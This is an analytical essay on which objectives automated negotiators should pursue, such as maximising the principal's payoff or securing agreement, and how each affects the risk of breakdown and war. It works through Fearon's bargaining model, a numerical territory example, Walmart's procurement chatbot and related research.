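# What Objectives Should Automated Negotiators Pursue, and How Do They Affect Escalation?

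## How automated bargaining can end in settlement or conflict

An automated negotiator is software that makes, accepts or rejects offers on behalf of a principal, which may be a person, a firm or a state. Some negotiators follow fixed rules, and others follow a policy learned from earlier bargaining. Newer ones often run on large language models and bargain in ordinary prose. In every case, someone has to decide beforehand how the software will rank possible outcomes, and that standard is the negotiator's objective. It may be a formula, a reward used in training or a written instruction. The aim may be to get as much as possible for the principal, to reach an agreement, to avoid conflict, or to find terms that are fair to both sides.

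These four objectives lead to different offers when one party does not know what the other will accept, even though they can all sound like descriptions of the same good negotiator. How much the difference matters depends on what happens when talks fail. A retailer that cannot agree with a supplier buys elsewhere, while two states that cannot agree over territory may go to war.

### Bargaining for one side

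Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, hiring enough human buyers to bargain with them would have cost more than the better terms were worth, so Walmart used a chatbot. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* describes how companies set up such systems. Buyers and the managers who will pay for the goods first choose which suppliers to approve and define the trade-offs they would accept, such as earlier payment in exchange for a lower price. The chatbot then presents alternatives to a human representing the supplier, without the buyer's involvement. Walmart's savings averaged between 7% and 10%. The suppliers' gains are less precisely quantified. They got better termination conditions, early payment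 or chances to sell more, and 83% of those who answered a survey liked being able to make a counteroffer.

Negotiation software varies widely in how much it may decide alone. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes tools that only draft terms and flag risks for a human negotiator, and a system at the shipping company Maersk that bargains over price but leaves the final agreement to a human expert. Walmart goes further and lets its software agree on replenishment terms for low-margin, frequently bought goods without human approval.

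The clearest diplomatic case comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which up to seven players contend for Europe as it stood before the First World War. Players negotiate, then all issue orders to their armies at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In the 1980s Kraus and Lehmann built Diplomat, an agent whose goal was to win the game. According to *Automated Negotiations*, Lin and Kraus's review of software that bargains with people, Diplomat estimated its rivals' attitudes to risk to judge whether they would keep their promises. It decided whether to keep its own partly at random, with odds that depended on its "personality" settings, which could change between games. Diplomat played well, and most of the human players could not guess which player was the software, but the games took so long that Kraus and Lehmann ran too few for a statistically significant result.

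According to public accounts, governments use AI to prepare for talks and leave the bargaining to people. Kirill Dmitriev, a Kremlin envoy in the talks over Ukraine, has described asking a model to sketch an agreement and then asking how the text could better reflect Russia's position. He did not disclose whether he had done this in the talks with the United States, according to Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială*. Software used this way helps one side but makes no offers, so it is not yet a negotiator. Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, thinks AI will become one. In Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025), he imagines AIs opening a negotiation and humans then settling the final pieces.

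A mediator stands between the parties and represents none of them. The United Nations had a similar role in mind in Libya in late 2020, when it used a platform called Remesh to collect and analyse the views of thousands of citizens during the peace process, according to Investor.bg's *АІ може да анализира кризи, но не можа да договаря мир*, a translated Bloomberg column. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington institute, has built a simulator that drafts a peace agreement for Ukraine from priorities its user enters, then rates how acceptable each provision would be to the main parties, according to UNIAN's *Моделі ШІ можуть допомогти Україні та РФ укласти мирну угоду*. Those ratings could help a mediator look for common ground or help a partisan find out how far to push.

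The four objectives pose a problem for a negotiator that represents a principal. Even if it has instructions to be fair and makes offers much like a mediator's, it still works for one party, and the other party has good reason to keep that in mind.

### What a deal is worth, and what happens without one

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party. A party's no-deal value, also called its reservation value, is the payoff it gets if no agreement is reached. No party should accept terms worth less to it than that. The bargaining range is the set of agreements that every party prefers to no deal.

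In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon imagines two parties who must divide $100, either of whom can start a fight instead. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. A fight is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each party, which is their no-deal value. Both parties prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30 to fighting, so the bargaining range runs from a 30–70 split to a 70–30 split. The range is $40 wide, which is the sum of the two costs of fighting, and it would shrink to a single point if fighting were free.

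In this example both parties have complete information, which Lin and Kraus define roughly as each negotiator knowing the state of the world and the others' preferences. Under incomplete information, a party lacks facts about another's payoffs, costs or beliefs. Walmart's chatbot, for instance, may not know the lowest price a supplier could accept. A common way to model this is to list the types of opponent the other party might be and assign a probability to each.

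### Breakdown and escalation

Bargaining breaks down when it ends without an agreement, whether or not the parties then fight. Breakdown can be harmless. In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two language-model agents negotiate how to divide a road between self-driving cars and cars with human drivers. In each round, both agents announce the share they claim, and they agree once the claims add up to no more than the whole road. If five rounds pass without an agreement, a formula splits the road in proportion to the traffic. In one condition, the researchers told both agents to get as much road as they could and gave them some background knowledge about traffic. The agreement rate, meaning the share of negotiations that end in a deal, was about 32%. The rest broke down, and the only consequence was that the formula applied.

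Escalation is a move to higher demands, threats or more harmful actions, and researchers use the word in two different senses. In bargaining experiments, it usually means that a party raises its demand or answers an offer with hostility. A seller who raises the asking price from 60 to 70 has escalated in this sense without harming anyone. In crisis simulations, it means moving towards actions that do more damage. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), language models played the leaders of two nuclear powers and had 30 options, ranging from total surrender through diplomatic posturing and conventional military operations to thermonuclear launch. Escalation there means moving towards the launch end of that range. Because these measures differ, any finding that an objective "reduces escalation" should be reported with the measure the study used.

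A high agreement rate therefore does not imply a low level of escalation. A state that mobilises its army and frightens its neighbour into signing can have an agreement rate of 100%, while a buyer who politely walks away from every poor offer has a low rate but has escalated nothing. The rate also treats all failures alike, so a negotiator that settles 99 disputes and starts a war over the hundredth scores the same as one that lets the hundredth lapse. Threats are not a dependable way to raise the rate either, at least among Payne's models, where they provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance.

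Neither measure shows whether the terms were good. Total surrender is the least escalatory option on Payne's ladder, and it ends the dispute at once. The road experiment had a milder version of this problem. When Zhou and colleagues told both agents to seek a fair division, the agreement rate rose to 99%, but in about a quarter of the trials the agents conceded so much that they left too much of the road unclaimed to use it efficiently.

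### Why costly conflict is a puzzle

In Fearon's $100 example, a settlement leaves the two parties with the full $100 between them, while a fight leaves them with $60, or $30 each on average. Both know this before they start, so why would they ever fight?

Fearon first shows how general the puzzle is. Suppose that A and B dispute something worth 1 to each of them, that A would win a war with probability p, and that war would cost them c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> respectively. War is then worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to B, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. Such a split always exists because the costs are positive. Showing that each side expected to gain more than it lost therefore doesn't explain a war, since both would still have done better with some bargain.

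The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, even if the parties estimate it differently, that neither side would rather toss a coin for the whole prize than take half of it, and that the prize is divisible. Fearon doubts that the last assumption fails very often, since states can add money or other issues to a deal, as when the United States bought Alaska from Russia. But he allows that compromise might not be possible in practice when the dispute is over who sits on a throne.

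Leaders can also be irrational, or can enjoy the gains of a war while their citizens suffer the losses. Fearon does not deny that such cases matter, but he sets them aside to ask how two rational governments that would each bear their own losses could fail to reach a deal both would prefer. He finds two main explanations.

One reason bargaining can end in conflict is private information together with a motive to misrepresent it. A government knows better than its rival how strong its army is and how willing it is to fight. If claiming to be ready for war brought better terms, a government that dreaded war would make the same claim, so the rival learns nothing from hearing it. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier the German secretary of state had already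 written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". An action such as mobilisation is easier to believe, because a less determined state would hesitate to take it. But actions that are believable for this reason tend to carry a risk of war themselves.

The other explanation is an inability to commit. Two states may see a division that both prefer to war and still fail to agree on it, because one of them would later have reason to break the agreement and nobody could stop it. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more. The Winter War followed, and Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to make a credible promise may have helped cause a war that both sides wished to avoid.

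Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. He argues that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is much like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Fearon had conceded part of this, since rival states always have secrets and a motive to bluff, and these facts alone cannot distinguish the crises that end in war from those that do not. The objection is more damaging to a historian than to someone choosing a negotiator's objective, who must choose before the dispute and can at most know the probability of war.

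### The territory example

A small numerical example lets us compare objectives under the same conditions. It is a version of Fearon's model in which one state makes a demand without knowing how much the other minds fighting.

States A and B must divide a territory worth 1. A's automated negotiator makes a single demand for a share x, which would leave B with 1 − x. B either accepts or goes to war. Each side wins a war with probability 0.5, and the winner takes the whole territory. War reduces A's payoff by 0.1 and B's by c, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 0.4. B knows c, but A knows only its distribution.

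The costs are in the same units as the territory, so a cost of 0.1 means that A would give up a tenth of the territory to avoid fighting. As in Fearon's model, a state's cost is relative to the value it puts on winning, so a low c may mean that B has a well-protected army or that it cares intensely about the land.

The payoffs from war follow directly:

A's war payoff = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.4

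B's war payoff = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − c = 0.5 − c

These are the two no-deal values. When B receives the demand, it compares the share on offer, 1 − x, with its war payoff, 0.5 − c. It fights if 0.5 − c is larger than 1 − x, which is the same as saying that c is smaller than x − 0.5. Since c is equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval 0.4 long, the chance that it falls below x − 0.5 is

Probability of war = (x − 0.5) / 0.4, for x between 0.5 and 0.9.

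If A demands half the territory or less, B always accepts, because getting half without a fight is at least as good as an even chance of winning it all in a damaging fight. If A demands more than 0.9 of the territory, B always fights. Between these two levels, each additional 0.04 of the territory that A demands raises the risk of a fight by ten percentage points.

| A's demand x | B's share if it accepts | B fights if its cost is below | Probability of war |
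|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 100% |

The bargaining range runs from 0.4, A's war payoff, to 0.5 + c. Even if B loses nothing by fighting, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.5, so every war in the example happens despite a deal that both sides would have preferred. If B's cost is 0.1 and A demands 0.7, B would get 0.3 by accepting and expects 0.4 from war, so it fights. A also expects 0.4 from war, so a division that gave A 0.55 and B 0.45 would have been better for both. A did not propose it because A could not observe c.

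The example is heavily simplified. B cannot make a counteroffer, and announcing its cost would not help, for the same reason that Russian warnings were so easy to dismiss in 1914. Any settlement holds, so there is no commitment problem and private information is the only source of war. Refusal leads straight to fighting, so breakdown and war are the same event and the agreement rate is one minus the probability of war. In a supplier negotiation or on Zhou's road, breakdown and conflict are separate events.

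### Four objectives

Lin and Kraus list several possible criteria for a good automated negotiator, including the highest payoff for itself, the highest combined payoff for both parties, and a high rate of agreement. They do not say which is best, but for their own review they call a negotiator proficient if it gets the best possible agreement for itself. Their list omits avoiding conflict, perhaps because the failures they have in mind are a party opting out or the status quo continuing. Avoiding conflict should be one of the criteria when a failed negotiation can lead to war.

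A negotiator that maximises its principal's payoff ranks outcomes by what A gets, so it counts the 0.1 that war takes from A's payoff but ignores B's loss. One that seeks agreement ranks any demand that B accepts above any that B refuses, and considers the terms second or not at all. One that aims to avoid conflict subtracts a conflict penalty, on top of A's own loss, whenever bargaining ends in war. One that seeks a fair or jointly beneficial outcome also counts B's payoff, either by looking at how evenly the two sides share the gains from peace or by adding their payoffs together. In the territory example, the sum cannot help to choose between settlements, because every division of the territory adds up to 1.

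## The case for maximising the principal's payoff

The simplest argument for maximising the principal's payoff is that software doing an agent's job should be as loyal as a human agent is expected to be. People who send someone to bargain for them expect that person to take their side, and an estate agent who quietly helps the buyer wrongs the seller. In English-speaking countries, the law of agency makes this expectation a duty of loyalty, which requires agents to act for their principal's benefit in the matters they handle. Walmart's chatbot commits Walmart's money, so if it were instructed to give the supplier's profits the same weight as Walmart's, it could concede a discount that nobody at Walmart had agreed to give up.

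A negotiator's loyalty to its principal has limits. A lawyer may not forge a document for a client, and a chatbot should not either. Within those limits, representing only one side is less ruthless than it sounds, because the supplier knows its own business better than Walmart does, can speak for itself and can refuse. A negotiator that tried to look after both parties would have to guess at the other side's needs, and its own principal might start telling it less.

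Maximising the principal's payoff is also compatible with a strong dislike of conflict. In the territory example, State A's war payoff of 0.4 already includes the damage from war. A negotiator that maximises A's payoff therefore gains nothing from fighting itself, and would accept any share above 0.4 if the only alternative were war.

By the same arithmetic, a negotiator should sometimes refuse a deal. If B's cost of fighting is 0.1 and A demands 0.7, a negotiator that accepted for B just to reach a deal would leave B with 0.3 instead of the 0.4 it expects from war. Most cases are less extreme, such as that of a buyer who should not pay $100 for a part available elsewhere for $90.

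### What negotiation competitions reward

Researchers who build negotiating software have often scored it by payoff. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) describes the 2011 edition of an international competition that drew programs from eighteen teams. The programs bargained in pairs, taking turns to make offers on as many as eight issues at once. Each had its own scoring function, which gave every possible deal a value between 0 and 1, and neither had access to the other's. If three minutes passed without a deal, both scored zero. In some scenarios, deals also lost value over time. In one about a laptop, a deal at the deadline was worth 42% of the same deal at the start. The organisers ranked the programs by their average score across all their negotiations.

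This ranking counted only what a deal was worth to the program that made it. The best programs tried to exploit opponents that conceded steadily. Against an opponent that would not concede, some programs took whatever deal they could get, while others also refused and risked scoring zero.

Baarslag and colleagues propose judging programs on more than average payoff, because some scored well only when the field included weak opponents to exploit, and did worse against the top programs or copies of themselves. The additional tests assess whether a strategy would remain a good choice if the other teams could switch strategies too. These tests measure how reliably a program scores, so they still leave out how its opponents fare.

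The competition is a poor guide to diplomacy because a program that failed to reach agreement lost only the deal, whereas a failed negotiation between states may lead to war. The rules also barred programs from carrying memory from one negotiation to the next, so they could not hold an opponent's earlier bad behaviour against it.

### The best demand in the territory example

A's negotiator has no reason to demand less than half the territory, because B always accepts a demand of half. Let d be the amount by which the demand exceeds half, so that d = x − 0.5. B then fights with probability d / 0.4, which is 2.5d. A gets 0.5 + d if B accepts and 0.4 if B fights, so

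A's expected payoff = (1 − 2.5d)(0.5 + d) + 2.5d × 0.4 = 0.5 + 0.75d − 2.5d²

This expression is largest when d = 0.75 / 5 = 0.15. A's best demand is therefore 0.65, which carries a 37.5% chance of war and gives A an expected payoff of 0.556, compared with 0.5 from the safe demand of half.

| A's demand | Probability of war | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.55 | 12.5% | 0.531 |
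| 0.60 | 25% | 0.550 |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.550 |
| 0.80 | 75% | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0.400 |

A's best demand is 0.65, where the expected gain from asking for slightly more land equals the expected loss from the added risk of a fight. Demanding another 0.01 gains A 0.01 if B still accepts, but it makes B 2.5 percentage points more likely to fight, and in a fight A loses the difference between its demand and 0.4. At a demand of 0.5, the extra land is worth about 0.01 to A, and the extra risk lowers its expected payoff by only 0.025 × 0.1 = 0.0025. At 0.65, B accepts only 62.5% of the time, so the extra land is worth 0.00625 on average, and the extra risk lowers A's expected payoff by 0.025 × 0.25, which is also 0.00625.

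Fearon describes this as a trade-off between risk and return. The more A demands, the more it gains if B gives way, but the more likely B is to fight. He proves that, for a wide range of beliefs about B's costs, A's best demand carries some risk of war unless A's own costs are large. Maximising A's payoff creates this risk only when A doesn't know B's cost, c. If A could observe c, it would demand 0.5 + c, which B would just be willing to accept. There would then never be a war, and A would get 0.7 on average.

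The payoff curve is nearly flat at the top, so A gains little by demanding 0.65 instead of 0.6. Its expected payoff rises by about 0.006, while the chance of war rises from 25% to 37.5%. On the stated numbers, the higher demand is still the right choice, because the expected payoff already includes A's losses from the extra wars. It is much less attractive to anyone who suspects that A would lose more than 0.1 in a war.

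The negotiator becomes more cautious as war becomes more damaging to A. If war reduces A's payoff by k, the best value of d is (0.4 − k) / 2. With k = 0.2, the negotiator demands 0.6 and the chance of war falls to 25%. Once k reaches 0.4, it demands half and there is no risk of war. A payoff maximiser therefore takes the damage from war into account only to the extent that someone has included it in k.

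That makes it important to identify the principal correctly, because software that maximises a leader's payoff can lower the state's. Fearon set aside leaders who enjoy the gains of a war while others suffer the losses, but a real negotiator may well take instructions from such a leader. For a leader who bears none of the damage, k is zero, and the best demand is 0.7, with a 50% chance of war. The leader's expected payoff from this demand is 0.6. The state's is 0.55, which is less than it would expect from a demand of 0.65.

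The payoff should also reflect the principal's attitude to risk. Apart from the cost of fighting, the calculation so far values an even chance of the whole territory the same as a certain half. Such an average suits a competition with thousands of negotiations better than a state that may fight one war in a generation. Suppose that A values a share x at √x, so half the territory is worth 0.71 and the whole is worth 1. If war still gives A an even chance of 1 or 0, less 0.1, its value is again 0.4. Demanding 0.65 now gives A 0.625 × 0.81 + 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.65, which is less than the 0.71 it gets from demanding half. Any other demand above half is also worse than demanding half, so A never risks war. The 37.5% chance of war assumes a principal that is indifferent to risk, and a more cautious state could maximise its payoff by avoiding war.

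### What repeated offers change

A single demand followed by war is a harsh rule, and most negotiators get a second chance. Suppose B refuses 0.65 and A can make another demand before anyone fights. If B refuses only when its cost is below 0.15, as in the original example, A learns from the refusal that B's cost is low. A would get 0.4 from fighting and could be sure of 0.5 by proposing an even split, so a payoff maximiser makes a second, lower demand. By the same calculation as before, the best such demand is 0.525.

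B can work this out in advance. If its cost is 0.3, it does better by refusing a share of 0.35 now and accepting 0.475 later, so it refuses as well. A refusal then no longer shows that B's cost is low, and A's opening demand becomes much less effective. That demand worked only because B expected a refusal to lead to war. Once a second offer is possible, a payoff maximiser would rather make one than carry out the threat.

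How much maximising the principal's payoff reduces the risk of war depends on the bargaining rules. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, by Fey and Ramsay, cites a model by Leventoğlu and Tarar in which states take turns making offers. In the standard version, a state cannot go to war in a round when it makes the offer. When Leventoğlu and Tarar removed that restriction, they found equilibria without war. In an equilibrium, neither side would gain by changing only its own behaviour.

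If a small change of this kind can remove the risk of war, a result from one set of rules may not hold under another. Fey and Ramsay therefore look for results that hold under every set. They use the revelation principle, a theorem which states that, whatever the rules, a simpler procedure could produce the same equilibrium outcome by asking each side to report its private information and giving neither a reason to lie. If no such truthful procedure can guarantee peace, no sequence of offers, threats or mediation can either. Their one firm requirement is that agreements be voluntary, so that a state may always fight if the terms give it less than it expects from war.

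### When a guaranteed peace is possible

Fey and Ramsay show that if the only secrets are the two sides' costs of fighting, some procedure can always guarantee peace. An arbitrator could propose to divide the territory according to each side's chance of winning, and both would prefer this to war whatever their costs. In the territory example that means an even split, though A could accept less. A expects 0.4 from war, and B expects at most 0.5, when its cost is zero, so any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.5 is acceptable to A and to every type of B. A's negotiator therefore takes on the 37.5% risk of war in pursuit of a higher payoff.

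Fey and Ramsay also prove that in any equilibrium without war, a state must expect the same terms whatever its cost of fighting, because otherwise the types with worse terms would imitate those with better ones. B must get at least half when its cost is zero, so it must get at least half in every case, which leaves A with at most half. A can get the extra 0.056 from demanding 0.65 only by accepting some chance of war. The same reasoning, applied to the territory example, shows that no procedure can give A more than 0.556 on average. Repeated offers can make A's position safer, but they can't give it a higher average payoff than its best single demand.

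Secrets about military strength are more dangerous. In a modified example, both sides know that war costs each of them 0.1, but only B knows A's chance of winning, which is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. War still destroys 0.2 in total, so if they shared what they know, there would always be a division both preferred to fighting. But when B is at its strongest, it expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting, while A, which knows only the average, expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. These add up to 1.1, so no division of 1 can give both sides as much as they expect from war.

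This is an instance of Fey and Ramsay's general condition, which they state as a minimum total cost of war. Equivalently, a procedure can guarantee peace only if the payoffs that each side's strongest type expects from war add up to no more than the prize. The condition always holds when the secrets are about cost, because each side's payoff from war is at most its known chance of winning. It may fail when they are about strength, because each side's strongest type can expect to do well against an average opponent.

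In the altered example, A could still avoid war by taking 0.3 and leaving B with 0.7, but A would then get less than it expects from fighting. No objective that holds A to at least its no-deal value can remove the risk of war entirely. A third party could remove it by adding 0.1 to what the two sides have to divide. Fey and Ramsay have this kind of subsidy in mind when they discuss powerful states and international organisations as peacemakers.

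In this example, the costs of war determine whether A chooses to risk war or can't avoid the risk. If the two sides' costs add up to less than 0.3, no procedure can guarantee peace. If they add up to at least 0.3 but less than 0.6, a procedure can guarantee peace, but a payoff maximiser making a single demand would still risk war to get more. At 0.6 or above, it would choose a demand that B always accepts. We therefore can't blame the objective for a war without knowing which of these ranges the costs were in.

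### Trades that fail under any procedure

Two states that would both suffer in a war know that some settlement is better, but a buyer and a seller may not know whether any deal is worth making, because the seller may value the object more than the buyer does. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied the sale of a single object when each party's value for it is private. They showed that, in general, no procedure can bring about every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy if each party can misstate its value and neither has to take part at a loss. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, treats this result as evidence that private information is a basic obstacle to beneficial agreements, and says the result depends chiefly on uncertainty about the gains from trade.

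If each party's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, trading whenever the buyer values the object more would produce an average gain of 1/6. The best feasible procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, which reduces the average gain to 9/64, or about 84% of the maximum.

In one procedure that can achieve this, both parties write down a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In the relevant equilibrium, a seller with a value of 0.3 asks for 0.45, and a buyer with a value of 0.5 offers about 0.42. Both have shaded their price to get better terms, so they miss a trade that would have gained them 0.2 in total. Across all possible pairs, about 44% of the worthwhile trades fail, though these are the ones with the least to gain. No procedure could have produced a larger total gain,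 yet the two negotiators would appear to perform badly if judged by their agreement rate.

The failures would disappear if both parties knew that a trade was worthwhile. If the seller's value were certain to be below 0.4 and the buyer's certain to be above 0.5, they could trade at 0.45. Fey and Ramsay point out that war differs because both sides know beforehand that fighting is wasteful. Their result on military strength shows that this knowledge may not be enough to secure a settlement when one side's secret also affects what the other can expect from fighting.

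Myerson and Satterthwaite's result limits what procedures can do for parties that pursue their own payoffs. A seller's negotiator with a different objective could always reveal the seller's true value, and the parties would then make every worthwhile trade. But a payoff-seeking buyer would offer slightly more than that value and keep almost all of the gain. The result also depends on how people value money. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can trade efficiently despite private information if they are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they are willing to pay. Some breakdowns may therefore be unavoidable, but the failure of a negotiation is not evidence that it had to fail.

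### Later dealings and third parties

A deal that benefits the principal now can damage a relationship it will need later. The natural reply is that the payoff should include this damage. If squeezing another $1,000 out of a supplier brings a 10% chance of losing future business worth $20,000 to the buyer, the expected loss is $2,000, and a payoff maximiser that counts this loss will not attempt the squeeze. The reply is convincing for losses that the principal itself bears, since it would want its negotiator to count them.

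Counting future payoffs can also make the negotiator harsher. Fearon observes that, to deter later challenges, states may exaggerate their willingness to fight, and that a reputation can form when similar disputes recur. A state that fights over one province may get better terms over the next. If the payoff covers both disputes, the best policy in the first could be harsher than if the payoff covered only that one.

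Harm to outsiders is a more serious difficulty. Suppose a war between A and B would drive refugees into a neighbouring state, C, causing C a loss of 0.1. If A cares about C's losses as much as its own, the same reply works, because A's cost of war rises to 0.2 and its negotiator demands 0.6 instead of 0.65. If A does not care, C's losses are not part of A's payoff. A designer who adds them anyway may be doing the right thing, but is no longer acting only on a duty of loyalty to A.

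Stretching the word "payoff" to cover everyone's interests does not help either, because the objective would then have little to do with the principal and the argument from loyalty would no longer support it. Other governments can make A's payoff include C's losses by making A pay compensation or by imposing sanctions on it. If they do not, and A is indifferent to those losses, a negotiator loyal to A will run a 37.5% risk of war without giving any weight to the refugees the war would create.

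## The case for securing agreement

A payoff maximiser needs accurate payoffs, and those are often hard to specify. A company buying shelving for its shops may not know what a longer termination notice is worth, but it can be fairly sure that most reasonable contracts are better than none. It might therefore tell its negotiator to put reaching a deal ahead of the exact terms.

The main argument for securing agreement is that failed deals waste more than bad terms do. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2022), a review of research on failed talks, gives the example of a seller who would take $200 for an item and a buyer who would pay $230. Trading at $225 instead of $215 moves $10 from the buyer to the seller, while failing to trade loses the whole $30 they could have shared. Failure is also common. In a survey by Schweinsberg and colleagues, 29% of respondents' most recent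 negotiations had ended without a deal, and an analysis they cite of 25 million eBay negotiations found that 55% ended that way.

Some of those failures were probably for the best. Respondents described their latest negotiation that ended without a deal. In 44% of cases neither side had wanted it to fail, in 39% one party had wanted no deal, and in 17% both had. So in more than half of these failures, at least one party thought it was better off walking away.

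Agreement is also easy to observe, because a contract is either signed or not, whereas a payoff depends on things that may not show up for years. Managers interviewed for MIT Sloan Management Review's study of automated procurement worried that the software would choose suppliers on cost alone and leave them with shoddy goods. A negotiator that maximised savings might well do that if nobody measured anything else. One that seeks only agreement has no reason to sacrifice quality for price, but also no reason to protect quality.

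The last argument is that relationships outlast a single bargain. Schweinsberg and colleagues cite evidence that a failed negotiation can damage the parties' relationship, their reputations and their chances of doing business later. A payoff maximiser can account for a supplier's goodwill only if the buyer puts a dollar value on it, which few buyers could do. Seeking agreement protects some of that goodwill without an estimate. But a bad deal can also sour a relationship, and Schweinsberg and colleagues warn that sabotage or litigation over a poor agreement may leave the parties worse off than having no deal.

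### Routine supplier contracts

These arguments are most persuasive for small, repetitive contracts. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, companies normally negotiate only with their major suppliers, the roughly 20% that account for about 80% of their spending. Without a chatbot, companies would often not negotiate with the rest at all.

Suppose a supplier would certainly agree to a 7% discount on a $10,000 contract, saving the buyer $700. An 8% discount would save another $100, but if the supplier refuses it, the buyer gets no discount. Demanding 8% therefore saves more on average only if the supplier accepts more than 87.5% of the time. A buyer with thousands of contracts this size also has little reason to pay someone to work out which suppliers would accept 8%.

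Walmart's results are consistent with this argument. Walmart executive Darren Carithers told Bloomberg that the company's negotiating software had reached deals with 68% of suppliers since 2021, according to Gizmodo. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that deals took days instead of weeks and that about three-quarters of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human. The software's maker says the chatbot bargained with 2,000 suppliers at once. In the survey reported by MIT Sloan Management Review, 67% of suppliers found the system easy to use.

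We can't tell from these figures whether it mattered that the remaining 32% of suppliers didn't reach a deal. Walmart first used the chatbot to renegotiate existing contracts, so when talks failed the old terms presumably stayed in force. Some of those suppliers may already have been selling as cheaply as they could.

Someone might also prefer to count deals because savings are measured against the price the buyer would otherwise have paid, and people can disagree about what that price was. Gizmodo and Fox Business both report average savings of 3%, well below MIT Sloan Management Review's 7% to 10%. The figures may use different baselines, or refer to different contracts or periods.

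Still, a rough measure of savings may be good enough to use. Genuine Cable Group, an American company with tens of thousands of suppliers, planned to pay its chatbot's provider out of the savings the software produced. This gives the provider a reason to care about the terms, whereas a fixed fee for every signed contract would give it less reason to resist a supplier who asked for more. Agreement makes most sense as an objective in routine purchasing, but payoffs are also easiest to estimate there.

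### A perfect agreement rate in the territory example

State B accepts any demand for half the territory or less, so a negotiator whose only objective is agreement does equally well whether it demands 0.5, demands 0.3 or gives B the whole territory. Since war is worth 0.4 to A, any demand below 0.4 leaves A worse off than war would.

The objective does not determine which of these demands the negotiator would make. A learned policy might keep whichever one it tried first in training, because no other would earn a higher reward. A language model might propose an even split by default, but A could not rely on that.

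A's government can partly fix this by setting a minimum acceptable share. If the minimum is 0.4, A never does worse than it would expect from war. But the negotiator is still indifferent between 0.4 and 0.5, a difference of a tenth of the territory, which is as much as A would lose by fighting. Fairness could guide the choice, but it is simpler to tell the negotiator to choose the best demand for A among those equally likely to succeed. It then demands exactly half, which makes peace certain and leaves A's expected payoff only 0.056 below what it could get by risking war.

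The negotiator risks war once its minimum exceeds one half. It always demands the minimum, because any higher demand is more likely to fail.

| Minimum share | Demand | Probability of war | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anything from 0 to 0.5 | 0% | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.4 | Anything from 0.4 to 0.5 | 0% | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 0.4, then best for A | 0.5 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 25% | 0.550 |
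| 0.65 | 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 100% | 0.400 |

With a minimum of 0.65 the negotiator behaves just like the payoff maximiser, and with a minimum of 0.9 it always ends up at war, even though its stated aim is agreement. Whoever chooses the minimum therefore makes most of the decision. Choosing 0.65 requires the same information about B's costs that a payoff maximiser would need, and choosing even 0.4 requires a sound estimate of A's own prospects in a war. If A's generals wrongly believed that they had an 80% chance of winning, they would put the value of war at 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A negotiator with that minimum would demand 0.7, and B would fight half the time.

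### How the agreement rate enters the score

A simple identity connects how often a negotiator agrees with how well it does on average:

Average score = agreement rate × payoff when a deal is made + breakdown rate × no-deal value

The payoff here is the average over deals, and the no-deal value is the average over negotiations that break down. Suppose one agent reaches a deal in 60% of its negotiations, with an average payoff of 0.8, and another reaches a deal in 95%, with an average payoff of 0.55.

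| | Agreement rate | Payoff per deal | Score if no deal is worth 0 | Score if no deal is worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective agent | 60% | 0.80 | 0.480 | 0.600 |
| Accommodating agent | 95% | 0.55 | 0.523 | 0.538 |

If a failed negotiation is worth 0, the accommodating agent scores higher, because 0.95 × 0.55 is more than 0.6 × 0.8. If a failed negotiation is worth 0.3, failures add 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to the selective agent's score but only 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 to the accommodating agent's, which puts the selective agent ahead. The two agents tie when a failed negotiation is worth about 0.12.

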